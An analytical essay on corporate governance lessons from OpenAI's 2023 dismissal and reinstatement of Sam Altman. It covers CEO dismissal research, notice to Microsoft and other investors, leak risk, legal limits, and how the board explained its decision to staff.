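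Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, started from an estimate that 2 percent of chief executives are dismissed each year and asked whether that rate was too low. To answer, he needed to know how costly directors believe a dismissal to be. No company publishes that figure, so he inferred it from directors' behavior with a method called structural estimation.

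The method starts with a model of how a sensible board would decide whether to dismiss a chief executive. Directors begin with a guess about a new chief executive's ability and revise it each year, using profits and other information such as market share or projects that haven't yet earned anything. They don't yet know the ability of any replacement. They dismiss the chief executive when *G*, the gain they expect from a replacement, is greater than *C* + *E*, where *C* is the cost to the company and *E* is any further cost that only the directors feel.

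The model predicts fewer dismissals as the cost of dismissing a chief executive rises. If dismissal cost nothing, boards would replace every chief executive who looked even slightly worse than the likely replacement. The researcher adjusts the unknown costs until the model's predictions fit what real companies did.

The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives the results in dollars. Boards behaved as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion. About $300 million of this was a real cost to the company, including severance pay, search fees and disruption. The other $1 billion was *E*. In the model, boards would dismiss 13 percent of chief executives a year instead of 2 percent if *E* fell to zero.

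*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) estimates the total cost as boards perceive it to be "at least $200 million", much lower than $1.3 billion. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a minimum and the second appears to be an average.

Taylor calls *E* entrenchment. It includes the stress of dismissing a chief executive, the loss of a friend or business ally, and directors' preference for a chief executive they feel comfortable with. He estimated that removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3 percent if nothing else changed. He found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, possibly because directors of well-known companies worry more about their public reputation.

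*E* could also include directors' fear that the staff would revolt. Researchers can observe disruption only at companies that dismissed their chief executive, and boards probably do so more often where they expect people to accept it. If directors elsewhere hold back because they think the company would collapse, a reasonable fear may appear in the model as excessive loyalty. Taylor's estimate is good evidence that directors are reluctant to dismiss chief executives, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to be reluctant, particularly at a company whose value depends on a few hundred researchers.

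### Chief executives who come back

Chief executives who return to the post, whom business journalists call boomerangs, are rare. Fortune (2020) reported that researchers at the University of North Carolina found 167 returns among 6,429 chief executives of listed companies between 1992 and 2017. Shares of companies with returning chief executives did 10.1 percent worse a year than shares of companies with first-time chief executives, according to Fortune (2023). The results were especially poor for founders and in fast-changing industries.

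Companies that recall a former chief executive are often already in trouble, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers tried to allow for this, and Semafor reports that the gap of about 10 percent remained against a narrower comparison group. A smaller, more recent count is less discouraging. Fortune (2023) reported that of 35 companies that had reappointed a former chief executive since 2018, 16 had gained value after the return and 19 had lost it.

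Investors tend to welcome the return of a former chief executive at first. Davidson, Tong and colleagues, in *Ignoring Rules of Succession*, found that boards were more likely to turn to a former chief executive when the current one fell ill or was injured, and that share prices rose on news of the return. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* points out that former chief executives are already known to employees and investors and need little time to learn the job.

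These findings don't fit a return within days, although a board could use them to argue against reinstating a founder. The returning chief executives in Fortune's more recent count had been away for an average of two years and four months. One explanation for their poor results is that the company and its market had changed in the meantime. Between Friday and Tuesday, OpenAI nearly lost its staff but otherwise hardly changed. A board in that position has to compare the returning chief executive with whoever could keep the company together, and the boomerang studies don't include that comparison.

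### Applying the results to a contested removal

The samples may leave out failed removals almost entirely. Taylor identified departures from an annual list of chief executives' pay. A chief executive dismissed on a Friday and reinstated the following Tuesday would appear on the list that year and the next, with no sign of the dismissal. Studies based on yearly records can therefore provide good evidence about removals that lasted, but they miss those that collapsed within a week. A board that relies on these studies to judge the risk of a removal will underestimate it.

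The dismissed chief executives in these samples also differ from Altman. Taylor cites research showing that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another company, the new company is typically 90 percent smaller and pays them much less. Most of them have poor alternatives to the job they lost and little to offer colleagues who might follow. Altman could go to Microsoft and take his staff with him, and few boards in these samples can have faced a similar situation.

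Profits and share returns are also the wrong measures of success for a board like OpenAI's, whose duty was to a charitable mission. A removal that was not reversed could lower the company's value and still succeed by the board's own standards. It could also raise the company's value and fail by those standards.

Some of the results are still useful to an AI company. Boards that planned for succession seem to have judged their chief executives sooner, and an early decision gives a board that may face resistance more time to prepare a successor. The evidence on delay suggests that a board can take its time over the permanent appointment if the company is stable, but should move much faster if the old chief executive already has somewhere else to go. How quickly it can act will depend partly on whether investors and partners will deal with the new chief executive from the first day.

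## Telling partners and investors before the announcement

A new chief executive can do little if the company's main partner stops supplying money or computing power. OpenAI's main partner, Microsoft, had committed about $13 billion but got only minutes' notice that the directors were dismissing Sam Altman. Earlier notice might have kept Microsoft neutral, but it might also have led Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to warn Altman.

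### What Microsoft and the other investors heard

Microsoft is usually said to have had one minute's notice before the public announcement, a figure from Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), which relied on an unnamed person familiar with the situation. Court records suggest the notice was slightly longer. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, and the announcement went online immediately after that. The court records are better evidence than one anonymous source, but in either case Microsoft had no time to do anything useful.

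Who called Microsoft probably mattered more than how many minutes' notice it got. Murati had probably not yet heard the board's full case, so she could tell Microsoft what was about to happen but not why.

The other investors seem to have heard nothing from the board. They were shocked, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023), and by Sunday Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working with Microsoft to bring Altman back. Some of them first heard about the dismissal from Altman himself. He reportedly called investor Ron Conway with the news, and Josh Kushner, who runs Thrive, came out of a meeting to find a missed call from him.

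The directors deliberately kept silent, reportedly because they believed that Altman would do anything he could to undermine them once he knew, and that Nadella might tell him.

### What Nadella has said since

On the Monday of the crisis, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance. He left open whether Microsoft would seek board seats (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

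Nadella was blunter in court in May 2026, where he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city." Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal and thought a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. According to GeekWire, he also testified that the directors never told him more about their reasons than they had told the public, and he wondered whether "jealousies" were involved.

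Microsoft was a defendant, and Elon Musk's lawyers were arguing that it had too much influence over the charity, so Nadella had a reason to stress how little he knew. But nobody seems to dispute that the board kept its plans from him.

He was complaining about the lack of warning and the lack of reasons. By Friday afternoon the lack of warning could do no new harm, but the lack of reasons continued all weekend, and Microsoft came up with its own explanation. At 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott emailed Microsoft's communications chief his "best understanding" of the dismissal, which was that Ilya Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the message.

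Nadella has not said he would have stayed neutral if a director had called him. A call before the decision would have given him a chance to object, which he may well have wanted. A partner who gets advance notice from directors will probably treat it as consultation.

### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted "on an abridged timeframe, without advance notice to key stakeholders", without a full inquiry, and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. The directors had expected his removal to ease internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilize the company.

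WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It ruled out other explanations, including concerns about product safety or security, OpenAI's pace of development, its finances, and its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the old directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

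OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the underlying evidence. The new directors declared full confidence in Altman and put him back on the board the same day, so they had an interest in closing the matter. The finding about notice is still credible because it fits Nadella's testimony and reports about other investors. The summary does not identify the "key stakeholders" or address whether telling them would have changed the result.

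The finding that the directors foresaw no upheaval helps to explain why they told so few people. They knew Altman would resist if he found out early, but apparently didn't realize he could resist just as well afterwards. They would therefore have seen calling Microsoft as a considerable risk with little benefit.

### What a partner controls

A partner has no vote on the chief executive, but it may control several things the company needs:

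- Computing. In 2023 OpenAI relied on Microsoft's servers to train its models and run its products. Some investors planned to enlist Microsoft in threatening to withhold computing and to sue, according to a Forbes report summarized by Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. There is no sign that Microsoft actually restricted OpenAI's access.
- Money it has promised but not yet paid. Microsoft had sent OpenAI only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, which was divided into stages and came largely as computing, as Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported during the crisis.
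- Licenses. Microsoft could keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if the two companies fell out. This made any threat to withdraw computing more credible, because Microsoft could have kept serving many of its own customers.
- Public endorsement. Microsoft's statement of support for Murati was a valuable thing for a new chief executive to have, and the board had done nothing to secure it.
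- Jobs. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff strengthened their threat to leave more than anything else it did.

Microsoft also had a contractual veto over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described by GeekWire. The memo's examples included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution, but not dismissing the chief executive. If the veto still applied in 2023 and covered the merger with Anthropic that the directors were considering, they would have needed Microsoft's consent to complete it, after giving Microsoft good reason to distrust them.

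### The risk of a leak

Anyone who learns of a removal beforehand might tell the chief executive or a reporter. Suppose each person told has a 5 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others. The probability that nobody leaks is then 0.95 to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of people told. Shorter notice leaves less time to leak. If the risk fell in proportion to the time, it would be about 0.2 percent per person for an hour's notice. The table uses 1 percent instead because people are most tempted to call someone just after they hear. All the rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured real ones.

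| People told | Chance the secret survives a day (5% risk each) | Chance it survives an hour (1% risk each) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

A board will find it hard to control how many people learn of the removal. A partner's chief executive will want to consult a lawyer, a finance chief and whoever manages the relationship with the company. If the board tells three people and each tells three more, 12 people know. Assuming each person has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the news within a day, the chance that it stays secret for that day drops from 86 to 54 percent.

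People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Telling one person who is 30 percent likely to warn the chief executive is about as risky as telling seven people who are each 5 percent likely to. At OpenAI, Nadella had the most to offer the board but was also among the most likely to call Altman.

Whether early notice is worth the risk of a leak depends on how much it would improve the removal's chance of holding. Suppose that chance is 30 percent if the board tells nobody, 50 percent if the partner learns early and keeps quiet, and 10 percent if the news leaks. Early notice then helps only if the news is more than 50 percent likely to stay secret. If each person told has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, the board can tell at most 13 people. If early notice would raise the chance of holding only to 35 percent, the news must be more than 80 percent likely to stay secret, and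 the board can tell at most four people.

OpenAI's directors would have chosen very different figures, since they did not expect serious disruption. If they thought the removal was 80 percent likely to hold without notice and 85 percent likely with it, giving notice would have made sense only if the secret was more than 93 percent likely to survive. At that threshold, a board can tell one person but not two. Murati was the only outsider they clearly told the night before. Secrecy was reasonable given what the directors believed, but they overestimated how likely the removal was to hold.

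A leak also does less damage once the directors have voted. Before OpenAI's four directors signed the document dismissing Altman, he needed to win over only one of them to deny the others a majority on the six-member board. After they signed, a warning to him would have removed the surprise but not reversed the decision. If voting first raises the removal's chance of surviving a leak from 10 to 25 percent in the first example, giving notice is worthwhile even if the chance of keeping the secret is only one in five.

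### A day, an hour or a few minutes

| When the partner hears | What the board can gain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A day before the announcement | An agreed statement, and assurances about money and computing | The partner lobbies directors, warns the chief executive or prepares to hire the staff |
| An hour before | A chance to explain the decision and ask for a short statement of support | The chief executive hears from the partner first |
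| Immediately after the vote, as the chief executive hears | The partner gets the board's account before the chief executive's | The partner resents having had no say, and has little time to prepare |

Microsoft's speed is the best argument against giving a day's notice. Murati made her call shortly before noon on Friday, and Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for its new subsidiary ready by 8:25 on Saturday evening. If Microsoft had learned of the removal at noon on Thursday and reacted as quickly, it might have had the papers ready by Friday evening, and staff would then have had somewhere to go on the first night.

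An hour's notice avoids most of that, but it gives a partner little time to do anything except react. For a partner who likes the chief executive, the quickest reaction is to call them.

A call to the partner after the vote is safest if the board can tell the chief executive at the same time. One director calls the chief executive while another calls the partner, and the board waits a short time before publishing. The board can't rely on secrecy during that gap because the chief executive already knows, but the partner has heard the news from a director first and has had a few minutes to ask questions. OpenAI's directors could have done this on Friday with no more risk than they took by letting Murati call.

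The same approach works for the lead buyer in a share sale and any other partner whose first public reaction will matter, including officials if the government is involved. The directors should divide the calls among themselves, because if one person makes five calls in a row, the last partner will learn of the removal from the news.

### When the partner is a listed company

News about OpenAI's leadership can move Microsoft's share price. Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2 percent to a record close on the Monday it announced that Altman was joining, according to Fortune (2023), though a single day's rise can have other causes. The financial connection between the companies has grown since. OpenAI accounted for about $10 billion, or 11 percent, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

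American law allows a private company to tell a listed partner about a removal for a genuine business reason, but it restricts what the people told can do. Anyone at Microsoft who had learned on Thursday that OpenAI was about to dismiss Altman could have broken insider trading law by buying or selling Microsoft shares, or by tipping off someone who did. The partner's lawyers would normally bar those people from trading, and might also suspend the partner's share buybacks. Those steps bring more people into the secret, and an unexplained trading ban suggests to others that news is coming.

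If the company removing its chief executive is listed, the SEC's Regulation FD also applies. It generally forbids telling selected shareholders important news before the public, unless they expressly agree to keep it confidential.

A board can reduce the problem by making its calls after the market closes. New York's stock exchanges close at 1 p.m. San Francisco time. OpenAI published its announcement between noon and 12:40 p.m. on a Friday, while Microsoft's shares were still trading. If the directors had started their calls just after 1 p.m., they would have had until Monday before regular trading resumed.

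### The partner's interest in the chief executive

A partner that depends on a company also tends to depend on the person it negotiates with. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In January 2023, Brad Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Altman had encouraged such hopes during negotiations in 2021, when he wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", GeekWire reported.

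OpenAI's directors had a duty to the charity's mission, and part of their complaint was that Altman resisted their oversight. Microsoft had no reason to share that complaint. The partnership was going well from its point of view, so even a full, early explanation might not have persuaded Nadella that the dismissal was necessary.

Microsoft's loyalty to Altman had limits, though. In the fall of 2023 Altman asked Nadella for billions of dollars more, and Nadella was at first willing. After the five-day crisis Microsoft reconsidered, even though Altman was back in charge, according to four people cited in The New York Times' *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*. This suggests that Microsoft wanted a partner that was unlikely to collapse suddenly, as well as one led by Altman, and a board could have appealed to that interest in stability.

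### Asking a partner not to recruit staff

Asking Microsoft not to hire OpenAI's employees would have been the directors' most useful request, but also the one most likely to be illegal.

California courts have applied the state's ban on most non-compete agreements (section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code) to some promises between companies not to hire each other's workers. Such promises may also violate federal antitrust law. In 2010 the U.S. Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach each other's staff. The companies settled, and four of them later agreed to pay employees $415 million. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes.

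The law is more lenient if a limit on hiring is reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project. Microsoft and OpenAI had such a project, and a narrow no-hire clause covering the people who worked on it might survive a legal challenge. A no-hire promise made on the eve of a removal would be much harder to defend, because its purpose would be to take away the staff's best alternative just when they needed it. Limiting the promise to a week would make it easier to defend but would not change its purpose.

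A partner can decide on its own not to make a mass job offer, since competition law targets agreements. But if a director asked it not to, employees' lawyers will argue that there was an agreement. It is safer for the board to make requests about the company rather than its workers, such as asking the partner to keep paying what it has promised, keep the computing running and announce that it will work with the new chief executive. These steps give employees a reason to stay without closing off other jobs.

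### Microsoft's position since October 2025

OpenAI restructured its commercial arm in October 2025, and the new terms changed Microsoft's leverage over the company and how much it stood to lose. Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft (2025) filed the announcement with the SEC the next day.

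Microsoft therefore has less control over OpenAI's computing supply. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business. In April 2026 the partners amended their terms again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that it could offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but withholding its servers would no longer cut off OpenAI's only supply.

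Other changes favor Microsoft. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's license to models and products runs through 2032 either way, though the license has not been exclusive since April. Microsoft is also allowed to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with others, so it would face fewer restrictions if it hired a dismissed chief executive and a large research team.

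Microsoft would now lose more, however, by taking OpenAI's researchers. That would damage a stake worth many times its original investment and a customer that provides a ninth of Microsoft's revenue. A future board could reasonably expect Microsoft to try harder to keep OpenAI together. Microsoft might support a credible successor or demand the old chief executive back at once.

OpenAI's board would also have more people to call today than in 2023, when Microsoft supplied nearly all of the company's computing and most of its money. A removal now would also concern Amazon and SoftBank, and each company the board warns adds several people who might leak the news.

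### Whether notice would have kept Microsoft neutral

Microsoft backed Murati publicly within a day even though the board had barely warned it, so the lack of notice did not by itself turn Microsoft against the removal. Its position changed over the weekend as senior researchers quit, OpenAI's own executives asked for Altman back and the directors kept declining to explain themselves. Earlier notice would not have prevented the resignations, and Nadella would still have wanted to keep the team away from Google and Musk.

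OpenAI's directors were probably right not to tell Microsoft before they voted to remove Sam Altman. A day's notice would more likely have given Altman a head start than kept Microsoft neutral. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, trusted Altman and was unlikely to accept the board's reasons without hearing his side. Microsoft could also prepare to take in OpenAI's staff in little more than a day.

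The directors should have called Nadella themselves instead of leaving it to Murati. If one of them had called as Altman was being told, given specific reasons and asked Nadella to support Murati for the next week, Microsoft might have taken longer to start planning for OpenAI's staff to leave. The call would have been worth trying, because it carried almost no risk and the removal collapsed in less than five days. But the directors needed reasons they were prepared to share, and when Nadella asked for them, he got little more than the sentence already on OpenAI's website.

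## Explaining the decision to staff and the public

OpenAI's directors gave their reasons in two sentences on Friday 17 November 2023 and offered no example in public before the outcome was settled. They later described under oath at least half a dozen incidents, most of which they could have described that Friday.

### The announcement

The board wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It added that it no longer had confidence in him. In the announcement on OpenAI's website, these two sentences came after a paragraph praising Mira Murati and predicting a "seamless transition".

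Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) pointed out that departing executives normally get faint praise or a euphemism. OpenAI's board instead said that Altman had been less than candid, so many observers assumed he had done something terrible. The board did not explain what he had been less than candid about, how often, or whether it had harmed anyone. Employees also learned nothing about their pay or the pending share sale. Field recalled that conspiracy theories spread on X immediately.

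The directors made an accusation serious enough to need evidence but gave none. They could have provided some by being specific, or made a bland announcement that needed little evidence.

The phrase "deliberative review process" was also risky. The WilmerHale review found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, and Ilya Sutskever testified that "the process was rushed" because the board was inexperienced. The directors would have struggled to answer any employee who asked what their review had involved.

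### Friday's staff meeting and Saturday's memo

Staff got their first chance to ask questions at a hastily called all-hands meeting after the dismissal, where Sutskever spoke for the board. At least two employees asked him whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript cited by The Information. He disagreed and said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was something "not ideal" about it.

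Sutskever's answer about the mission gave people the wrong idea. Some employees took it to mean that Altman had been developing the technology too fast, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Sutskever was responsible for limiting the harm OpenAI's AI might do to society, so staff were likely to hear almost anything he said as a comment on safety. He also had not expected them to feel strongly about the dismissal, so he probably had few answers prepared.

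On Saturday morning, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap sent staff a memo, which Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). He wrote that executives had held several conversations with the board, and that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

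Customers and investors needed to hear that the accounts were sound and their data was safe, but Lightcap's memo hurt the board's case. It described a misunderstanding between Altman and the board, although the directors had accused Altman of misleading them. It also ruled out safety as a reason for the removal, although four of the six incidents that Tasha McCauley later confirmed concerned safety reviews or the appointment of a safety expert. The directors complained that Altman had misled them about safety reviews, which is different from saying that OpenAI's products were unsafe. The memo did not make that distinction, and the directors do not seem to have corrected it in public.

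In the memo, Lightcap pledged full support to Murati but added that the executives "still share your concerns about how the process has been handled". Staff could conclude that their managers were unhappy with the board too.

After taking over on Sunday night, Emmett Shear also said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Earlier that day the board had issued a second statement, which blamed Altman's "lack of transparency" and again gave no example. Within three days, employees had heard that the dismissal was about the mission, poor communication and transparency. Someone who knew the incidents could see how these explanations fitted together, but few employees knew about them.

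### The executives' ultimatum and two small examples

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a 30-minute ultimatum in which executives gave the directors the option of explaining themselves, so some executives may still have been open to persuasion. Murati later testified that the board "wasn't transparent" about the dismissal, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from court.

Business Insider reported on Monday that Sutskever had passed on two examples to staff. Altman had supposedly given two people the same project and given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Staff were unconvinced and angry. The first example may refer to an episode in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, where Sutskever says that Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever considered lying. An employee who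 heard only a one-line version must have thought it was an ordinary management mistake.

The board's representative may have done more harm by giving these examples than by saying nothing, because staff could then reasonably assume that the directors had nothing worse.

The directors also undermined their explanation by discussing Altman's return. He told the jury that he doubted candor was the full reason for his dismissal, because "they asked me to come back the next morning," the Daily Journal reported. Altman has an interest in making this argument, and the directors may only have been exploring a settlement. But employees who heard about the talks could draw the same conclusion, since a board that could not trust its chief executive would be unlikely to want him back within a day.

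### The reasons Toner gave later

In December 2023, Helen Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, but she still declined to give details, according to Fortune (2023).

Helen Toner gave her first extensive account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show, where she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, as Hetzner (2024) reported. She said he had spent years withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", according to the transcript quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. She now gave examples, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had lied to other directors to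 try to push her off the board.

The trial and Keach Hagey's book filled in details that would have made these complaints easier to judge:

- Of the three GPT-4 enhancements that Altman said the joint safety board had approved, Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- The startup fund was worth $175 million. Adam D'Angelo began asking about it after other guests at a dinner raised possible conflicts of interest, and the directors then learned that Altman owned it. Toner testified that this troubled them because he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
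- Altman wanted to make a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd while expecting him to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after three directors objected, according to Toner's deposition, which Heath published in part. Hurd was one of the two people whom staff later proposed as new directors.

Altman testified that he held the fund position temporarily, because giving it to an executive with OpenAI equity would have had bad tax consequences, and that he never received money from it, Lopatto and Field reported. He might well have given the same explanation in November 2023, so the board needed to know it before using the fund as an example.

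Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" led to the dismissal, not any one action. This helps explain the vague announcement. A board can name a single offense such as fraud, but a pattern consists of many small events, each of which may have an innocent explanation. Toner said she wasn't surprised to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things." An outsider might reasonably have asked why the directors had put up with this for a year.

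### Why the board said so little

The directors felt unable to name Murati as a source, according to the passage from Hagey's book quoted by Reece. *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter* quotes Toner's later remark that people had seen Altman retaliate against critics and "were really afraid of what might happen to them". That was a good reason to withhold Murati's screenshots, but it doesn't explain why the directors withheld what they knew themselves. Of McCauley's six incidents, at least four concerned Altman's dealings with the board: the delayed safety appointment, the three enhancements, ChatGPT, and the claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The directors could have described all four without quoting an employee.

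Altman could have sued for defamation if the directors had published something false and damaging about him. As a public figure, he would normally have had to prove that they knew it was false or seriously doubted it. California law also gives some protection to statements made without malice to people who share an interest in the subject, and this can cover an employer's explanation to its staff. The directors had already taken some of this risk by publicly accusing Altman of a lack of candor.

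The risk was higher for claims they had not checked. Sutskever's memo included a claim about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sutskever had heard it third-hand, from Lightcap through Murati, and never asked Lightcap about it. He also testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge of whether Altman supported or opposed that review. Fear of a lawsuit was therefore a sensible reason to leave out those two matters, but a poor reason to leave out everything.

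The directors reportedly kept the announcement short on the advice of lawyers. A lawyer reviewing a press release will look for sentences that someone could sue over, and leaving them out avoids that risk. The directors had to weigh that against the damage silence might do to the company, which depended more on how staff and investors would react than on the law. They also needed a lawyer who worked only for them. Toner told the Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to pressure her into reversing the decision.

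The lack of a prepared explanation probably mattered most. The directors had a 52-page memo, but there is no sign that they had a short statement to read to staff. They expected a seamless transition, so they had little reason to write one. By the time they needed it, they were also negotiating with Altman, looking for a new chief executive and considering a merger with Anthropic. Four people with other jobs had to agree on every word, and the company's communications staff worked for executives who wanted the decision reversed.

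### How people interpret silence

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) why silence can be damaging. If a seller could prove a product is good but says nothing, buyers should assume it is bad. The argument weakens if the seller might have another reason for keeping quiet.

In an example with invented figures, an OpenAI employee on Friday weighs four possible reasons for the chief executive's removal. She gives financial wrongdoing a 25 percent chance, a safety dispute 25 percent, a pattern of deceiving the board 30 percent and a power struggle 20 percent. If she believes Lightcap's memo, she rules out the first two. The other two keep their ratio of three to two, so deception rises to 60 percent and a power struggle to 40.

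The directors then say nothing more all weekend. Suppose she thinks a board with solid examples of deception would stay silent 30 percent of the time, and a board without any would do so 90 percent of the time. The probability of deception and silence is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the probability of a power struggle and silence is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A power struggle is now twice as likely as deception, at 67 percent to 33 percent.

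If the board had told her why it could not yet give examples and had promised an independent review, she might have thought that even directors with solid evidence would stay silent 80 percent of the time. The chance of a power struggle would then be about 43 percent. A board that cannot share its evidence can still benefit considerably from giving a believable reason for withholding it.

### Research on explanations

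The most useful study would compare specific and vague reasons for dismissing a chief executive whose staff could all leave, but nobody seems to have done one. The closest evidence about staff comes from other kinds of bad news.

In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), Jerald Greenberg compared three factories owned by one company, which cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of them and left it unchanged at the third. At one of the factories with a pay cut, the company's president spent about 90 minutes explaining the cut with figures and answering questions. At the other, workers got a meeting of about 15 minutes and hardly any reasons. Theft rose at both, but it rose less where workers had heard the full explanation, and fewer of them resigned. The pay cut was the same at both, so the explanation may have made the difference. But the factories could have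 differed in other ways, and the full explanation was also more sympathetic.

*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined 54 samples from earlier research and found that people given an explanation for a decision generally thought it fairer and were less inclined to retaliate. Excuses, in which decision-makers point to circumstances beyond their control, worked better than justifications, in which they accept responsibility and defend the choice. A board that removes its chief executive can offer only a justification, the less effective of the two, because the removal is plainly its own choice.

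Dedman and Lin examined 251 departures of British chief executives between 1990 and 1995 in *Shareholder Wealth Effects of CEO Departures* (2002). Many companies never formally announced the departure. When companies did, their share prices tended to fall, especially if the chief executive had been dismissed or had left for another job. This is weak evidence for saying little, because companies probably announced the departures that mattered most, and the study compared announcements with silence, not detailed reasons with vague ones. OpenAI's directors could not have kept Altman's departure quiet in any case.

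### What a communication plan contains

A communication plan for a contested removal has five main parts. The table sets each against what OpenAI's staff received.

| Part of the plan | What the board prepares | What OpenAI's staff received |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of grounds | Two or three incidents that the directors can document | An accusation with no example |
| Spokesperson | One independent director who answers all questions about the grounds | Sutskever on Friday, Lightcap on Saturday, Shear on Sunday |
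| Staff meeting | A meeting within hours, led by the successor | An impromptu meeting where Sutskever took the questions |
| Pay and shares | Written answers, including what is still unknown | Nothing in the announcement |
| Independent review | A start date and a reporting date, announced on the first day | Shear's promise of a report within 30 days, made after the weekend's talks had failed |

The statement of grounds is the hardest part to write. Using only matters that the directors knew about themselves, OpenAI's board might have written something like this:

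> We learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. Mr. Altman told us that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but we later found that it had approved only one. When we discussed adding directors, he misreported one director's views to another. We cannot supervise the company if we cannot rely on what its chief executive tells us.

This version names no employee, and the directors could have supported it with their own records and recollections. It leaves out the startup fund because Altman had an answer that the directors would have needed to examine first. Some employees would not have cared about the first example, since ChatGPT had made the company famous. The second is stronger because it concerns a factual claim that anyone with access to the records could check. All four directors should approve the exact text before they vote, and their own lawyer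 should mark any sentence that needs better evidence.

The spokesperson should be an independent director, so that the successor can run the company. The successor leads the staff meeting and tells people who is in charge of their projects, but refers questions about the reasons for the removal to the director. Other executives will want to write to their own teams, as Lightcap did. The board can't stop them, but it can give them the statement first and promptly correct anything that contradicts it.

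Employees will also want to know whether they will be paid on the usual date, whether their equity will continue to vest and whether their visas are safe. The board can answer those questions with confidence, but it cannot promise that a tender offer will close, because the buyers decide that. It can say whether it has spoken to the lead buyer and what day staff will hear more. If the board promises that the offer will close and it doesn't, staff will have good reason to doubt the board's account of the dismissal as well.

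An independent review helps only if the board promises it early and sets a realistic date. WilmerHale needed about three months, so Shear's 30-day deadline would probably have allowed only a preliminary report. A board could promise to name the reviewer within a week, publish first findings within a month and complete the review within four months. The reviewer may conclude that the dismissal was a mistake, and directors who could not accept that result should not offer a review. They should make clear that the removal stands during the review, or everyone will treat the new chief executive as a caretaker.

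While the plan is in use, no director should discuss the former chief executive's return unless the whole board has agreed to it, because a private conversation about reinstatement can undo a good public explanation within hours.

### Whether staff would have accepted any explanation

Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* has the subheading "Would it have mattered if we knew at the time?" Skeptics have good reasons to answer no. Employees had a share sale at stake, many of them admired Altman, and people readily find fault with an argument when accepting it would cost them millions of dollars.

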